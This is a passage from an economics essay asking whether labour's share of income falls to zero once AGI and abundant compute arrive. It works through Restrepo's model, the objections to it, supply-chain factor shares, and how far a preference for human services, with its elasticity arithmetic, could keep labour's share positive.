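In the table's last row, the price of machines no longer matters. Once machines can do every task as well as people, nobody has a reason to pay a person more than a machine costs for the same work. If a robot does a day's work for 50 dollars, a worker can earn at most 50 dollars for that work.

A cap on wages does not by itself bring labour's share of income to zero. The share goes to zero if the number of machines also keeps growing and the number of people doesn't keep up. Suppose 100 people and 100 robots each earn 50 dollars a day, so labour receives half of all income. With 900 robots labour receives 10 per cent, and with 9,900 it receives 1 per cent, even though each person still earns 50 dollars.

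Ray and Mookherjee argue in *Growth, Automation, and the Long Run Share of Labor* that labour's share converges to zero because investors can keep buying machines but can add to their own ability to work only up to a point. As capital grows, firms automate more tasks, even without new inventions. Real wages could still rise indefinitely.

In Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), Trammell reports that every standard model of automation and growth has this property, and compares humanity to the population of Italy. Italians earn a small share of world income because there are few of them, but more than they would if they were alone in the world.

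### Restrepo's argument

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) gives the fullest account of the limiting case and makes two assumptions. The first is that the economy develops artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as knowing how to do every kind of useful work with a finite amount of computing power (compute). For physical work, compute also includes the energy and machinery involved. The second is that the supply of compute grows without limit.

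Restrepo then divides work into two kinds. The economy can't keep growing without bottleneck work, and if the supply of that work stays fixed while everything else expands, its price rises without limit. Examples include producing food and energy, maintaining infrastructure, delivering goods and advancing science. The supply of supplementary work can stay fixed while the economy grows, without the work becoming enormously expensive. Examples include arts and crafts, hospitality, design, customer support, and the work of judges and perhaps academic economists.

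In this model, all bottleneck work is eventually automated, while people may keep some of the supplementary work. If farming were left to people, for example, AI would produce ever more of everything else while the food supply stayed fixed, and the food supply would limit the whole economy's growth. Using some compute for farming would then be worth more than using it anywhere else. Bottleneck work is therefore automated even though David Ricardo's principle of comparative advantage seems to suggest that people and AI could divide it between them. Under that principle, two trading partners both gain when each concentrates on what it does relatively best.

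#### From multiplying to adding

Today, machines make workers more valuable. Suppose output equals the square root of the number of machines multiplied by the number of workers. If the number of machines quadruples, output doubles, and so do wages.

Once AI can do every bottleneck, a worker adds to output in the same way as extra compute. If a task takes 5 units of compute an hour, an hour of a person's work on it frees those 5 units for something else. Restrepo therefore counts people and computers in the same unit. Let *Q* be the economy's compute, *H* the compute needed to replicate everyone's work, and *A* the output that one more unit of compute produces. If all work is a bottleneck, output is

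*Y* = *A* × (*Q* + *H*).

Restrepo assumes constant returns to scale, meaning that doubling every input doubles output. Doubling the combined pool therefore doubles output. A worker earns *A* times the compute needed to replicate them. Workers earn the most by doing whichever of their tasks takes the most compute to replicate.

Suppose one unit of compute produces 10 dollars of output a day, and it takes 5 units to do the work of any one of the economy's 100 workers. Each worker then earns 50 dollars a day, and total wages are 5,000 dollars a day no matter how much compute there is.

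| Compute (units) | Output from compute | Total wages | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 5,000 | 33 per cent |
| 10,000 | 100,000 | 5,000 | 4.8 per cent |
| 100,000 | 1,000,000 | 5,000 | 0.5 per cent |

Supplementary work adds a further term to the formula, but it can't preserve the labour share. Suppose potters stay in business because nobody has used compute for pottery. If replicating a potter takes compute worth 50 dollars a day, the work stays human only if potters earn less than that, because otherwise automating it would be profitable.

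This step assumes that buyers will accept a pot made by a machine. Restrepo considers the "human touch" but argues that a good enough AI therapist, available at any hour, could make up for the lack of it. If buyers want human participation and no amount of compute can make up for its absence, the cap on wages would no longer hold.

#### How far away the limit is

By Restrepo's figures, the world's computers can perform about 10²¹ calculations a second and a human brain the equivalent of 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸, so all the computers together match between 1,000 and 100,000 brains. Restrepo suggests that capacity might reach 10⁵⁴ calculations a second in the very long run, which would make labour's share of income too small to measure.

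The nearer future looks less extreme, because matching 8 billion brains would take between 80,000 and 8 million times as much computing capacity as existed in about 2023. Capacity grew a thousandfold between 2007 and about 2023. At that pace it would match all human brains 26 to 37 years after 2023, when labour's share could still be up to a half under the formula. Another 16 years of growth would cut that maximum to about 0.1 per cent. These dates assume that replicating a worker takes as much computing as a brain does, and the fall would come sooner if AI were more efficient.

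#### Wages on the way there

Restrepo also argues that workers as a group earn more with AGI than they would without AI. If a few thousand people set up a zone where they worked exactly as people did before AI, they would earn the old wages. A competitive economy produces as much as its resources allow, so moving people into the zone can't raise total output, and they must already be contributing at least the old wage outside it. Some kinds of workers can still lose even though total pay rises.

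How wages change depends on what limits automation. If compute is scarce, firms automate each worker's easiest tasks first, and wages change gradually. If the limit is a missing algorithm, firms adopt it as soon as it appears, and wages can jump up or down. When a worker's last task is automated, their pay drops suddenly to the cost of the equivalent compute. Shortly before that, a worker whose skill is the last obstacle to automating a bottleneck can earn a very high wage.

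In an extended version of the model, AI also does scientific research. Technology then makes both compute and workers more productive, so wages in the formula are no longer constant. Suppose compute grows by 20 per cent a year and technology by 10 per cent. Output grows by about 30 per cent and wages by about 10 per cent. Once compute far exceeds human work, labour's share halves roughly every three and a half years, even though pay doubles roughly every seven.

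Restrepo observes that if half of us stopped working today, the economy would collapse, whereas in the AGI world "we would not be missed".

### Objections to the limit result

Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) respond in *Discussion* that compute can't replace people at all in some work, such as sport, where spectators value the athletes' struggle and achievement. But they don't think this weakens Restrepo's theory much, because output can grow without limit even if AI does only some tasks, as long as those tasks are enough to sustain growth. If the value of an extra athlete stays limited while output grows, athletes' share of income still goes to zero.

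Their objection to constant returns is more serious. Restrepo uses one formula both for how firms produce goods and for how much people value them, so doubling everything always doubles welfare. But as people get richer, they spend a larger share of their budgets on health care, entertainment and education, and they may reach a point where they want no more of some goods. Restrepo's result doesn't depend on how well tasks substitute for one another, but it depends on spending patterns staying the same as everyone gets richer.

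The supply of compute is another weak point. Annual gains in the performance of ordinary computer processors slowed from 52 per cent in 1994–2003 to 4 per cent in 2015–2018. The specialised chips that AI uses have kept improving for longer but face the same physical limits. Between 2014 and 2023, better algorithms improved language models as much as a 22,000-fold increase in compute would have. Better hardware contributed the equivalent of a 45-fold increase, and most of the remaining progress came from spending more. If algorithms and hardware both stopped improving, each further increase in compute would cost proportionately more.

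If compute stopped growing, the labour share would stop falling. With 10,000 units of compute in the example above, it would stay at 4.8 per cent. Thompson and colleagues think an economy could get stuck in this way. They cite an estimate that people would remain cheaper for many visual tasks for decades, even if the cost of automation halved every year. That estimate is less relevant to AI that many firms share, because Li and colleagues found that sharing makes far more automation worthwhile. A slowdown in chips would probably delay the fall by years or decades, and only a permanent end to growth in compute would prevent it.

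Thompson and colleagues also doubt that workers will gain. Restrepo compares full automation with an economy that has no AI, but today's workers already benefit from partial automation and could lose part of that benefit. Owners of AI might also gain enough political power to pay workers less than they contribute.

In their podcast episode *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, the economists Benzell and Fradkin discuss a further problem with the no-AI zone. People there would need land, wood and energy, and AI firms might outbid them. Restrepo accepts that the argument fails if such resources are scarce, but expects AI to expand their supply. If it didn't, wages could fall while landowners got richer.

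Benzell and Fradkin also question how useful a limit is for predicting the labour share at any particular date. Benzell thinks it more than 90 per cent likely that the share will fall very far within a century of AGI, perhaps to between 5 and 20 per cent, but less than 10 per cent likely that it will fall below 1 per cent. Fradkin also considers a share below 1 per cent unlikely in that time. These are personal judgements, but it is useful to distinguish a very large fall from a fall to almost zero. For most people alive today, a labour share of 10 per cent would be nearly as large a change as a share of zero.

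### Other routes to zero, or above it

Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh (2024) focus on how complex human work can get. Nottingham's *Under what conditions do humans lose wage share?* describes their four scenarios. In one, tasks can be endlessly complex, so there are always some that machines can't do, and people keep their share of income, at least initially. In another, the human brain's finite capacity limits how complex tasks can get, so machines eventually pass that limit and labour's share collapses. In a third, the same collapse happens sooner. In the last, society reserves certain jobs for people, such as those of priests and judges, even though machines could do them. If there are enough of these jobs, wages can keep growing, but society gives up a growing part of the output it could have had.

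Two arguments together make it hard to rely on work becoming endlessly more complex, even though new occupations keep appearing. First, Nottingham quotes a reply that the new tasks in a list such as O\*NET usually recombine old abilities. Prompt engineering, for example, consists of deciding what you want, writing it down, reading the answer and judging it, all of which people did before AI. If machines can match the underlying abilities, they can do a new task as soon as it appears. The reinstatement effect would then stop helping workers even if the economy kept producing new job titles. Second, Nottingham credits Trammell with the point that high wages in the remaining tasks give firms a strong reason to automate them.

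*Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) starts from the fact that AI learns from data that economic activity produces. Call recordings, legal files and logs of office work help developers train AI to do the work that generated them. Whether firms eventually automate everything depends on how easily buyers switch between tasks and how quickly additional data stops helping.

In this model, human work is less safe when tasks are poor substitutes, because buyers keep paying for tasks they can't do without, and that produces the data needed to automate them. This reverses the usual intuition that buyers' need for a task protects the people who do it. Wages rise at first and then stagnate while output keeps growing, so labour's share falls towards zero. If buyers can easily switch to other tasks, automation may stay partial, with capital concentrated in a few data-rich tasks, and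 wages can grow without limit. However, if training on one task also improves AI at related tasks, and these links connect the whole economy, full automation follows in either case. Language models learn across many kinds of work, so the links are probably strong for office jobs.

Even so, the fraction of tasks that people do falls slowly in this model if the amount of capital is fixed. It follows a power law, so each halving takes longer than the one before. Suppose people do 10 per cent of tasks after 10 years, and the fraction halves whenever the elapsed time doubles. They still do 5 per cent after 20 years and 1.25 per cent after 80. If the fraction halved every 10 years instead, they would do less than 0.1 per cent after 80 years. If capital can also accumulate, growth becomes explosive, but wages still stagnate in the long run.

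A positive limit appears in Ansari, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *No Last Mile*. They argue that AI needs constant upkeep by people. Rules change, customers want new things and software updates break old tests, so people have to keep checking AI's work, handling exceptions and writing new standards. In their model, the fraction of workers who do this upkeep is

*γδ* / (*γδ* + (1 − *α*)(*r* + *δ*)).

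Here *γ* measures how much AI's reliability adds to output, *δ* is the fraction of that reliability that goes out of date each year, *r* is the interest rate, and 1 − *α* is labour's weight in ordinary production. If a 1 per cent improvement in AI adds 0.05 per cent to output, a fifth of its reliability goes out of date each year, the interest rate is 5 per cent and labour's weight is 0.6, the result is about 6 per cent. Ansari and colleagues estimate 5 to 7 per cent. The result is above zero as long as some reliability goes out of date each year.

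The 5 to 7 per cent figure is the fraction of workers doing upkeep. It doesn't measure their share of national income or set a floor under the labour share. The other 93 to 95 per cent still work in ordinary production, where people remain indispensable because the model assumes a fixed weight for labour. The model also assumes that only people can do the upkeep, but that work could be automated too if AI can learn to check AI.

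### Counting the whole supply chain

All these models describe an economy in which machines can produce some goods without human work. Trammell doubts that this has happened yet. When Imas suggested to Patel that some production was already fully automated, Trammell replied that this is true only of the last step, and that people still do much of the work of making the parts and the machines.

Economists can measure this with network-adjusted factor shares, which divide a product's price between labour and capital along its whole supply chain. Suppose a phone sells for 500 dollars and robots do nearly all the assembly:

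| Stage | Price charged | Paid to suppliers | Wages | Income from capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assembling the phone | 500 | 300 | 20 | 180 |
| Making the chips and screen | 300 | 100 | 150 | 50 |
| Producing the materials and power | 100 | 0 | 80 | 20 |
| Whole chain | | | 250 | 250 |

Labour receives only 10 per cent of the income earned in the assembly plant, but half of all the income from the phone. Counting the wages of the people who helped to build the robots would raise labour's share further, because part of the assembler's 180 dollars pays for replacing worn-out robots.

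Trammell told Patel that the network-adjusted capital share of American computer and electronic products has been very stable at around 50 per cent. Patel's rule of thumb is that capital receives 30 to 40 per cent of income in the economy as a whole. So capital's share is only moderately above average even in one of the most technologically advanced industries. Trammell gave no source for the figure, but the reasoning doesn't depend on its exact size.

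In the task model, making a phone includes tasks in the chip factory, the mine and the power station as well as on the assembly line. If machine work becomes very cheap while some of the other tasks still need people, those people can receive a large part of the phone's price, as in the table of poor substitutes. Even a lights-out factory is only one part of such a chain, so past automation gives us little evidence about what would happen if a whole chain ran without people.

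Trammell expects such chains to appear. Few buyers care whether people built the machines that make other machines, so once robots can match human minds and bodies, capital will probably produce more capital without human help. A product whose network-adjusted capital share approached 100 per cent would be the first evidence that the economy was entering the conditions Restrepo describes. Trammell thinks the effect on the economy-wide labour share would still be ambiguous, because people might get all they want of the fully automated goods and spend the rest of their money on things they want a person to provide.

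## How does a preference for a human in the loop change the result?

The models in which labour's share falls to zero assume that a buyer who can get the same result from a machine won't pay extra for a person. Imas's main counterexample, in the interview with Patel, is a visit to the doctor. Doctors see patients, but they also fill in insurance forms and phone drug companies. Suppose software takes over everything except the conversation in which the doctor explains the diagnosis and offers support. If patients will pay enough extra to have that conversation with a person, the doctor still has paid work, however good the software becomes.

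Imas, in *What will be scarce?*, also counts teachers, nurses, therapists, childcare workers, guides and clergy as relational. Imas thinks the usual example of a ballerina or concert pianist is misleading, because relational work could be the one remaining task in many ordinary jobs. The type of job also affects how widely the income is shared. In the Forethought essay, Trammell warns that a few top entertainers could sustain the labour share while typical wages shrank as a fraction of income. Doctors see patients one at a time, so a preference for human doctors would support many more workers.

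Economists had thought of this exception before 2026. Korinek and Juelfs (2023), in *Preparing for the Non-Existent Future of Work*, list a preference for human providers among the objections to the idea that labour will become redundant, and call the resulting jobs "nostalgic". Imas gives the preference a much larger role, but accepts that labour's share may well shrink and argues only that it will stay substantial.

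### Three reasons to keep the doctor

The doctor may get better results, for example by noticing that the patient has misunderstood the treatment. The law may require, or the patient may want, someone who can answer for mistakes. Or the patient may want to hear the news from another person. Only the last of these is a human premium in the strict sense, because it remains when the result is otherwise the same.

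Imas explained the difference to Patel by comparing people with horses. Travellers wanted to get somewhere, so they gave up the horse when something else took them there faster. The relational argument works only if replacing the person lowers the value of the service.

Real cases often mix the reasons. Starbucks automated more of its coffee-making and cut staff, then decided this was a mistake and began hiring more baristas for each shop. Imas treats the reversal as a sign that customers value people. But the company's chief executive, Brian Niccol, credited handwritten notes on cups, ceramic cups and comfortable seats, and the seats don't depend on baristas.

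Art has a similar problem. EIG's *AI and the Economics of the Human Touch* describes a supposed Picasso that sold for 2 million dollars and turned out in 2008 to be a forgery. The owner was unhappy, although the copy looked exactly like Picasso's work. But a person presumably painted the forgery too, so the case shows that buyers care who made a painting but doesn't show that they would pay more for a painting by any human than for one by a machine.

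### Better results

Michael Wong's *The Skill Content of AI* (2026) gives the strongest argument that people will keep getting better results than AI at some tasks. Wong argues that AI learns from records, but some skills, such as a teacher's ability to sense when a student has given up, come only from living through situations that no record captures. In his model, a task can require both recorded knowledge and this first-hand skill. If the two are poor substitutes within the task, and AI has none of the first-hand skill, AI can't do the task at any price. People then keep some tasks permanently, and their wages rise as everything else gets cheaper.

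Wong's example is IKEA, whose chatbot came to resolve about 47 per cent of customer inquiries. The company retrained 8,500 call-centre workers as remote interior designers, who plan rooms with customers. Wong also cites an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues with management consultants. On a task that combined company data with an executive interview, consultants who used GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer than those who worked without it.

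GPT-4 dates from 2023, so the experiment is weak evidence about what AI can do now. The model also depends on AI having no first-hand skill at all. If developers can teach AI even some of this skill, from recordings of consultations or from robots' sensors, and extend it with more compute, the permanent floor disappears. Farboodi and colleagues argue that economic activity generates training data, so developers will probably have plenty of material.

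Daniel Susskind adds in *What will remain for people to do* that machines needn't work the way people do. Economists once thought that diagnosis was safe from automation because doctors couldn't put their judgement into rules. Software now diagnoses some conditions by comparing a photograph with many thousands of others. Likewise, many customers who seemed to need a friendly cashier or accountant turned out to need only a way to pay or to file a tax return.

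Once machines are better at the work, this reason for keeping a person disappears, and it may even become a reason not to keep one. As Trammell told Patel, one poor step can spoil a product whether a person or a machine does it, so a slow or error-prone person could lower the quality of a process that machines otherwise perform very well. Many of today's relational jobs may exist because machines can't yet do the work. Imas notes that care, education, hospitality and similar fields employ nearly 50 million Americans, but that number doesn't show how many customers would pay for a person once machines could do these jobs.

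### Someone to answer for mistakes

A client may want a lawyer because a lawyer holds a licence, is accountable for the advice and can lose the job over it. Imas told Patel that licensing and accountability rules will keep people in the loop even where no one values their company. Trammell expects these rules to be transitional, since societies have changed their political arrangements many times, and those that let AI run more of their institutions may out-compete the rest.

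Susskind distinguishes two kinds of moral argument for keeping a human in the loop. Some people want a human judge because they think human decisions are fairer or easier to explain. A good enough machine would defeat that argument. Others think a person ought to judge another person whatever the quality of the verdict. Better machines don't refute that view, but Susskind expects it to become harder to maintain as their verdicts improve relative to human ones.

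Even a permanent legal requirement to involve a human might preserve very little labour income. Suppose a doctor earns 200 dollars an hour and a visit lasts 15 minutes, so the doctor's time costs 50 dollars. If the law requires only a signature, which takes a minute, the doctor's part costs about 3 dollars. The profession would survive but lose most of its pay. A rule that requires a full conversation would protect far more. Empiricrafting, Benzell and Fradkin's podcast, concludes that social and physical limits of this sort will probably keep labour's share above zero for centuries, but that share could still be very small.

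### The wish for a person

Chess suggests that the preference for a human in the loop can survive much better machines. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and adding a human player to a chess program may no longer improve its play. Yet by late 2022 chess was more popular than at any time since the 1972 world championship. Susskind thinks that spectators value the achievement of a human mind. Trammell accepts this and expects that people will always pay more to watch human footballers than robots.

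Medicine and care involve a different wish, for sympathy. Susskind distinguishes understanding what someone feels from feeling something in response. AI already does well at understanding, and may surpass people at it. But a dying patient may want someone who shares the sorrow, which a machine that feels nothing can't do. Spending depends on what the patient believes about the machine, so the premium for a human could shrink if people came to believe that AI systems had feelings, whether or not they did.

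Susskind also doubts that anyone's preference for a person is absolute. A patient who would choose a human doctor over equally good software may still choose the software if it is much more likely to catch a cancer. Restrepo asks whether anyone would deny sick children the best AI treatment because it lacked a human touch. Presumably very few would. But these objections are weaker against Imas's example, in which the patient gets both the AI's diagnosis and the doctor's company, than against a doctor who diagnoses alone. The patient has to choose between them only if the doctor's involvement makes the result worse or uses up money the patient would rather spend elsewhere.

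In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), participants who trusted AI more were also more likely to say they would pay something for automated services, with odds about one and a half times as high, but they did not offer larger sums. The median monthly offer was 2 dollars for mental health and emotional support, 5 dollars for medicine and physical health, and 8.99 dollars for help at work. The low figure for emotional support is consistent with a wish for human company, but people might also offer little because they can already talk to a chatbot for free. Some of today's preference for people is probably caution about AI, which would fade as trust grows.

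Companies can also change people's tastes. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) points out that an AI system can learn which emotional states keep people engaged and so shape the preferences it serves. A company that sells AI therapy would profit if its clients stopped missing a human therapist. Imas suggested to Patel that evolution might counteract this, because people who prefer human company are more likely to find a partner and have children. Patel replied that this depends on how people reproduce in future. Natural selection also takes many generations, so it is a poor safeguard against technology that improves every year.

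### The price of one visit

Suppose a visit to the doctor costs 200 dollars, of which 50 pays for the doctor's time with the patient and 150 for everything else, such as records, tests, insurance claims and diagnosis. If software then does everything else for 10 dollars, a visit with the doctor costs 60 dollars. A visit with software alone costs about 10 dollars if the software can also talk to the patient for almost nothing.

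The patient keeps the doctor if the human premium is at least 50 dollars. The old price of 200 dollars no longer matters. If the doctor also makes the result slightly worse, the premium has to cover that loss as well, so a patient with a premium of 80 dollars would accept a loss worth up to 30. The premium can be zero. In a market experiment with games, *Creative destruction* (2026) found no evidence that buyers intrinsically preferred human-made ones, though players don't spend time with a game's designer as patients do with a doctor.

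When the patient keeps the doctor, labour receives 50 of the 60 dollars, or 83 per cent of the price, but total wages may still have fallen sharply. If all of the original 200 dollars went to people, wages per visit have fallen by three quarters, and patients would have to make four times as many visits to restore total wages. Since the price has fallen from 200 to 60 dollars, that requires a price elasticity of demand of about 1.15. With an elasticity of exactly 1, visits rise to 3.3 times their original number and total wages end up 17 per cent lower.

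Labour's share across the economy also depends on what patients do with the 140 dollars they save on each visit:

| Use of the 140 dollars saved | Labour's income from the original 200 dollars | Labour's share |
|---|---|---|
| All on machine-made goods | 50 | 25 per cent |
| Half on machine-made goods, half on human-in-the-loop services | 108 | 54 per cent |
| All on human-in-the-loop services | 167 | 83 per cent |

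The table assumes that people receive 50 of every 60 dollars spent on any human-in-the-loop service, as they do for the visit, and none of the money spent on machine-made goods.

The clinic may also pay the doctor a salary instead of a fee per visit. *The Reverse Big Push* (2026) models a firm that either keeps its full team working with AI or automates part of it. Keeping the team makes the service more valuable to clients and leaves the firm with more of each dollar of sales, but adds to its payroll. If the team earns the clinic an extra 20 cents per dollar of sales and costs an extra 100,000 dollars a year, the clinic needs at least 500,000 dollars of annual sales to justify keeping it. With fewer sales, the clinic would automate even if patients pay a premium for a human. Layoffs at other firms also reduce local spending, which can push more firms below their threshold and lead them to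 automate too.

### When the doctor becomes dearer

Patients differ in how much they value the doctor, and the average premium isn't enough to predict what happens when the price of the doctor's time rises. For example, two towns of 100 patients each could both have an average premium of 48.50 dollars. In the first, the premium is 80 dollars for 30 patients, 55 dollars for another 30 and 20 dollars for the other 40. In the second, it is 75 dollars for 60 patients and 8.75 dollars for the other 40.

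| | Patients who keep the doctor at 50 dollars | Doctors' income | Patients who keep the doctor at 70 dollars | Doctors' income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First town | 60 | 3,000 | 30 | 2,100 |
| Second town | 60 | 3,000 | 60 | 4,200 |

The towns look the same while the doctor costs 50 dollars. When the price rises to 70, doctors in the first town lose income and doctors in the second gain. A survey that reported only the average premium, or only the number of patients who now choose the doctor, would not show the difference.

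### The spending ratio for the whole economy

The same question arises for all spending, because machines keep getting cheaper and human services therefore keep getting dearer by comparison. Let *P* be the price of a unit of human service divided by the price of a unit of machine-made goods, and let *H* and *M* be the quantities that people buy. The elasticity of substitution, *σ*, gives the buyers' response. When *P* rises by 1 per cent, *H* falls by *σ* per cent relative to *M*. If *σ* is the same at every price, then

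*H* / *M* = *k* × *P*^(−*σ*).

Here *k* is the ratio that buyers choose when the two cost the same, so it measures the strength of their taste for human services. Spending is price times quantity, so multiplying both sides by *P* gives the ratio of spending on human services to spending on machine-made goods:

spending ratio = *k* × *P*^(1 − *σ*).

The exponent is positive, and the ratio rises with *P*, only if *σ* is below 1. With equal weights (*k* = 1), the share of spending that goes to human services is:

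| Price of human services relative to machine-made goods | *σ* = 0.5 | *σ* = 1 | *σ* = 1.5 | *σ* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 50 per cent | 50 per cent | 50 per cent | 50 per cent |
| 10 times dearer | 76 per cent | 50 per cent | 24 per cent | 9 per cent |
| 100 times dearer | 91 per cent | 50 per cent | 9 per cent | 1 per cent |
| 10,000 times dearer | 99 per cent | 50 per cent | 1 per cent | 0.01 per cent |

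The column for 0.5 works like cost disease in the task model. In that model the protection ended once machines could do every task, but here it comes from buyers' tastes, so it can continue after full automation.

The share of spending that goes to human services can rise while the quantity people buy falls. When human services are 100 times more expensive than machine-made goods and the elasticity of substitution between them is 0.5, people buy a tenth as much human service as machine-made goods but spend ten times as much on it. *Execution and Evaluation* (2026) derives the equivalent result for a firm that combines workers with AI. Better AI always reduces the human work in each unit of output, but it reduces labour's share of the cost only if the elasticity of substitution between workers and AI is above 1.

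In *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), more AI lowers labour's share whenever the elasticity of substitution between people and AI is above 1, but lowers wages only when it is above about 3. Between those values, workers earn more while their share shrinks. The figure of 3 depends on that paper's other assumptions. The elasticity also describes production, whereas Imas's argument depends on consumers' preferences.

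### Why today's premium does not settle the limit

A strong taste for human services with a high elasticity eventually loses to a weak taste with a low one. Suppose one group of buyers would spend 90 per cent of its money on human services if they cost the same as machine-made goods, and its elasticity is 2. Another group would spend only 10 per cent, and its elasticity is 0.5. Their shares of spending on human services change as follows:

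| | Same price | 100 times dearer | 10,000 times dearer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong taste, elasticity 2 | 90 per cent | 8 per cent | 0.1 per cent |
| Weak taste, elasticity 0.5 | 10 per cent | 53 per cent | 92 per cent |

In the long run, human workers would earn far more from the group with the weak taste for human services than from the group with the strong taste, but an experiment run today would probably rank the groups the other way round. If human services and machine-made goods were equally plentiful, the group with the strong taste would pay three times as much for an extra unit of human service as for an extra unit of machine-made goods, and the group with the weak taste would pay about one eightieth as much.

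The share of spending in these tables also differs slightly from the labour share, because human-in-the-loop services use some machines, as the 10 dollars in the doctor's visit shows, and because people save part of their income. Suppose people save 30 per cent of their income, all of their savings go to machines built by other machines, and they spend 91 per cent of the rest on human services. If workers receive the whole price of those services, labour's share of income is about 64 per cent.

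### Trammell's example

A constant elasticity is a convenient assumption, but buyers' behaviour may change as they get more of everything. In the Forethought essay, Trammell describes a consumer whose satisfaction *u* depends on machine-made goods *K* and human services *L*:

*u* = 10(1 − e⁻ᴷ) + (1 − e⁻ᴸ).

The number e is about 2.718, and e⁻ᴷ shrinks towards zero as *K* grows, so machine-made goods can never give more than 10 units of satisfaction, and human services can never give more than 1. The preference for people is mild, because the first bit of machine-made goods is worth ten times as much as the first bit of human service, and the consumer can live well with no human services.

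Prices in a competitive market are proportional to marginal utility, the satisfaction that a little more of a good adds. For machine-made goods this is 10e⁻ᴷ and for human services it is e⁻ᴸ. Multiplying each by its quantity gives spending, so if people alone produce the human services, labour's share is

*L*e⁻ᴸ / (*L*e⁻ᴸ + 10*K*e⁻ᴷ).

The number of people doesn't grow in the example, so *L* stays at 1 while machines multiply:

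| Machine-made goods (*K*) | Satisfaction from them, out of 10 | Machine-made goods that one unit of human service costs | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.04 | 29 per cent |
| 1 | 6.3 | 0.1 | 9 per cent |
| 2 | 8.6 | 0.3 | 12 per cent |
| 5 | 9.93 | 5.5 | 52 per cent |
| 10 | 9.9995 | 810 | 99 per cent |

Between *K* = 5 and *K* = 10 the quantity of machine-made goods doubles, but each unit loses more than 99 per cent of its value relative to human services, so total spending on machine-made goods collapses. Trammell notes that the exact numbers aren't essential. Labour's share rises towards 1 for any fixed upper limit on the satisfaction that machine-made goods can give, as long as more of them always adds a little and the supply of human services is fixed. If satisfaction instead grew with the logarithm of *K*, with no upper limit, each doubling of *K* would halve the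 value of a unit and the shares would stay constant.

The labour share in the table falls before it rises. While *K* is below 1, demand for machine-made goods is strong enough that spending on them grows with the supply. With *L* fixed, the share responds to a small increase in *K* as if the elasticity of substitution were 1/*K*, which is 2 when *K* is 0.5 and 0.2 when *K* is 5. An economist who measured the elasticity while *K* was below 1 would get an accurate value above 1, but would be wrong to conclude from it that labour's share was heading for zero. A falling labour share today is therefore compatible with a high one later, though it doesn't make one likely.

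Restrepo assumes that enough compute can always make up for the missing human touch, so the premium is a finite amount of compute. In Trammell's example, this is true only at lower levels of *K*. When *K* is 1, an extra 0.19 units of machine-made goods would fully compensate the consumer for losing every human service. Once *K* passes about 2.8, no amount would, because more machine-made goods could add less satisfaction in total than the human services provide. Similarly, a patient who would give up a human doctor today for a small discount might refuse to do so for any number of extra gadgets once they already had plenty.

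### Why standard growth models miss this case

Most growth models combine everything an economy produces into a single quantity called output. People consume part of it each year and turn the rest into new machines, always giving up the same amount of consumption for each machine. Under this assumption, labour can stay scarce in producing what people consume only if it also stays scarce in building machines, where few buyers care whether a human did the work.

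In Trammell's alternative, robots can build more robots without help, while consumption still depends on both robots and people. The price of machines then falls relative to the price of what people consume, as it has in recent decades. Suppose half of all robots make consumer goods and the other half each build one new robot a year. If a tenth of all robots wear out annually, the stock grows by 40 per cent a year. If the consumer in Trammell's example starts with *K* = 1, labour's share of total income (including the value of the new robots) is about 5 per cent at first, 43 per cent after five years and 98 per cent after seven.

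The economy in this example ends with more than ten times as many robots as it started with, yet nearly all its income goes to people, because another robot is worth almost nothing. If robot factories had needed human workers, robots would have multiplied more slowly and labour's share would have taken longer to recover. Needing people to make machines can therefore delay the high labour share that a preference for people would produce.

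Growth models also tend to assume that rich and poor people divide their budgets in the same way. This simplifies adding up their spending but rules out human services being a luxury. Restrepo's result needs a similar restriction, as Thompson and colleagues objected.

Some economists who conclude that labour's share falls to zero state a condition that a preference for people would violate. Ray and Mookherjee require that firms can automate every sector, and they explain in a 2021 draft of their paper that labour's limiting share can be positive if any one of their conditions fails. A sector in which buyers pay for a person's presence cannot be automated, by definition, however capable machines become. But labour's limiting share could still be tiny, and its size depends on how soon people have enough of everything else. The consumer in Trammell's model reaches that point because the most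 that machines can offer stays fixed at 10, but Trammell expects inventors to keep raising that maximum.

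## Do people spend more on human services as they get richer?

In Trammell's example, labour's share recovers only once people have nearly all the machine-made goods they want. Imas makes a less extreme claim, based on economic history, in the April 2026 essay *What will be scarce?*. Automation lowers the price of machine-made goods, which raises real income because the same pay buys more. Richer people shift their spending towards goods with a high income elasticity, and many of these are services in which the person is part of what the buyer pays for. Spending and jobs therefore move into the relational sector.

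Suppose a family spends 60,000 dollars a year, 40,000 on machine-made goods and 20,000 on human services. If machine-made goods halve in price, the family can buy the same things as before for 40,000 dollars and has 20,000 left over. If it spends half of that on tutors, restaurants and childcare, human services rise from a third of its budget to a half. If it spends all of it on more machine-made goods, human services stay at a third.

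Imas cites farming as a precedent. About 40 per cent of American workers farmed in 1900, and fewer than 2 per cent do now. Machines made food cheap, but people can eat only so much, so they spent the money they saved on manufactured goods and later on services. The comparison is imperfect because people who left farming moved into work that machines couldn't yet do, whereas people who lose office jobs to AI might have to rely on work that machines can do but that buyers prefer a person to do.

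Imas applies the argument mainly to rich economies and accepts that the labour share may shrink without falling to zero. Land, energy and computing power may also absorb much of income. Developing countries that depend on making commodities for rich ones could do much worse.

A reader commented that the essay assumes people in general will share in the gains. This is a serious gap. If AI eliminates the family's 60,000-dollar salary, cheap goods won't help it hire a tutor, and relational workers will depend on what the owners of machines buy. Imas notes that billionaires spend heavily on handmade clothes, art and hand-prepared food, but doesn't say what share of their income this takes.

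### Cost disease and the income effect

Cost disease moves spending towards human services by making them more expensive relative to other things. The income effect changes spending even if relative prices stay the same, because people want a different mix of things as they get richer. Imas relies mainly on the income effect, which would favour the relational sector even if every industry automated at the same speed.

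The standard demand formula with a constant elasticity of substitution has no income effect, since rich and poor buyers who face the same prices divide their budgets identically. Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri (2021), in *Structural Change with Long-run Income and Price Effects*, use a formula that adds one. For services and manufactured goods, it is

spending ratio = *k* × *P*^(1 − *σ*) × *C*^((1 − *σ*)(*ε* − 1)).

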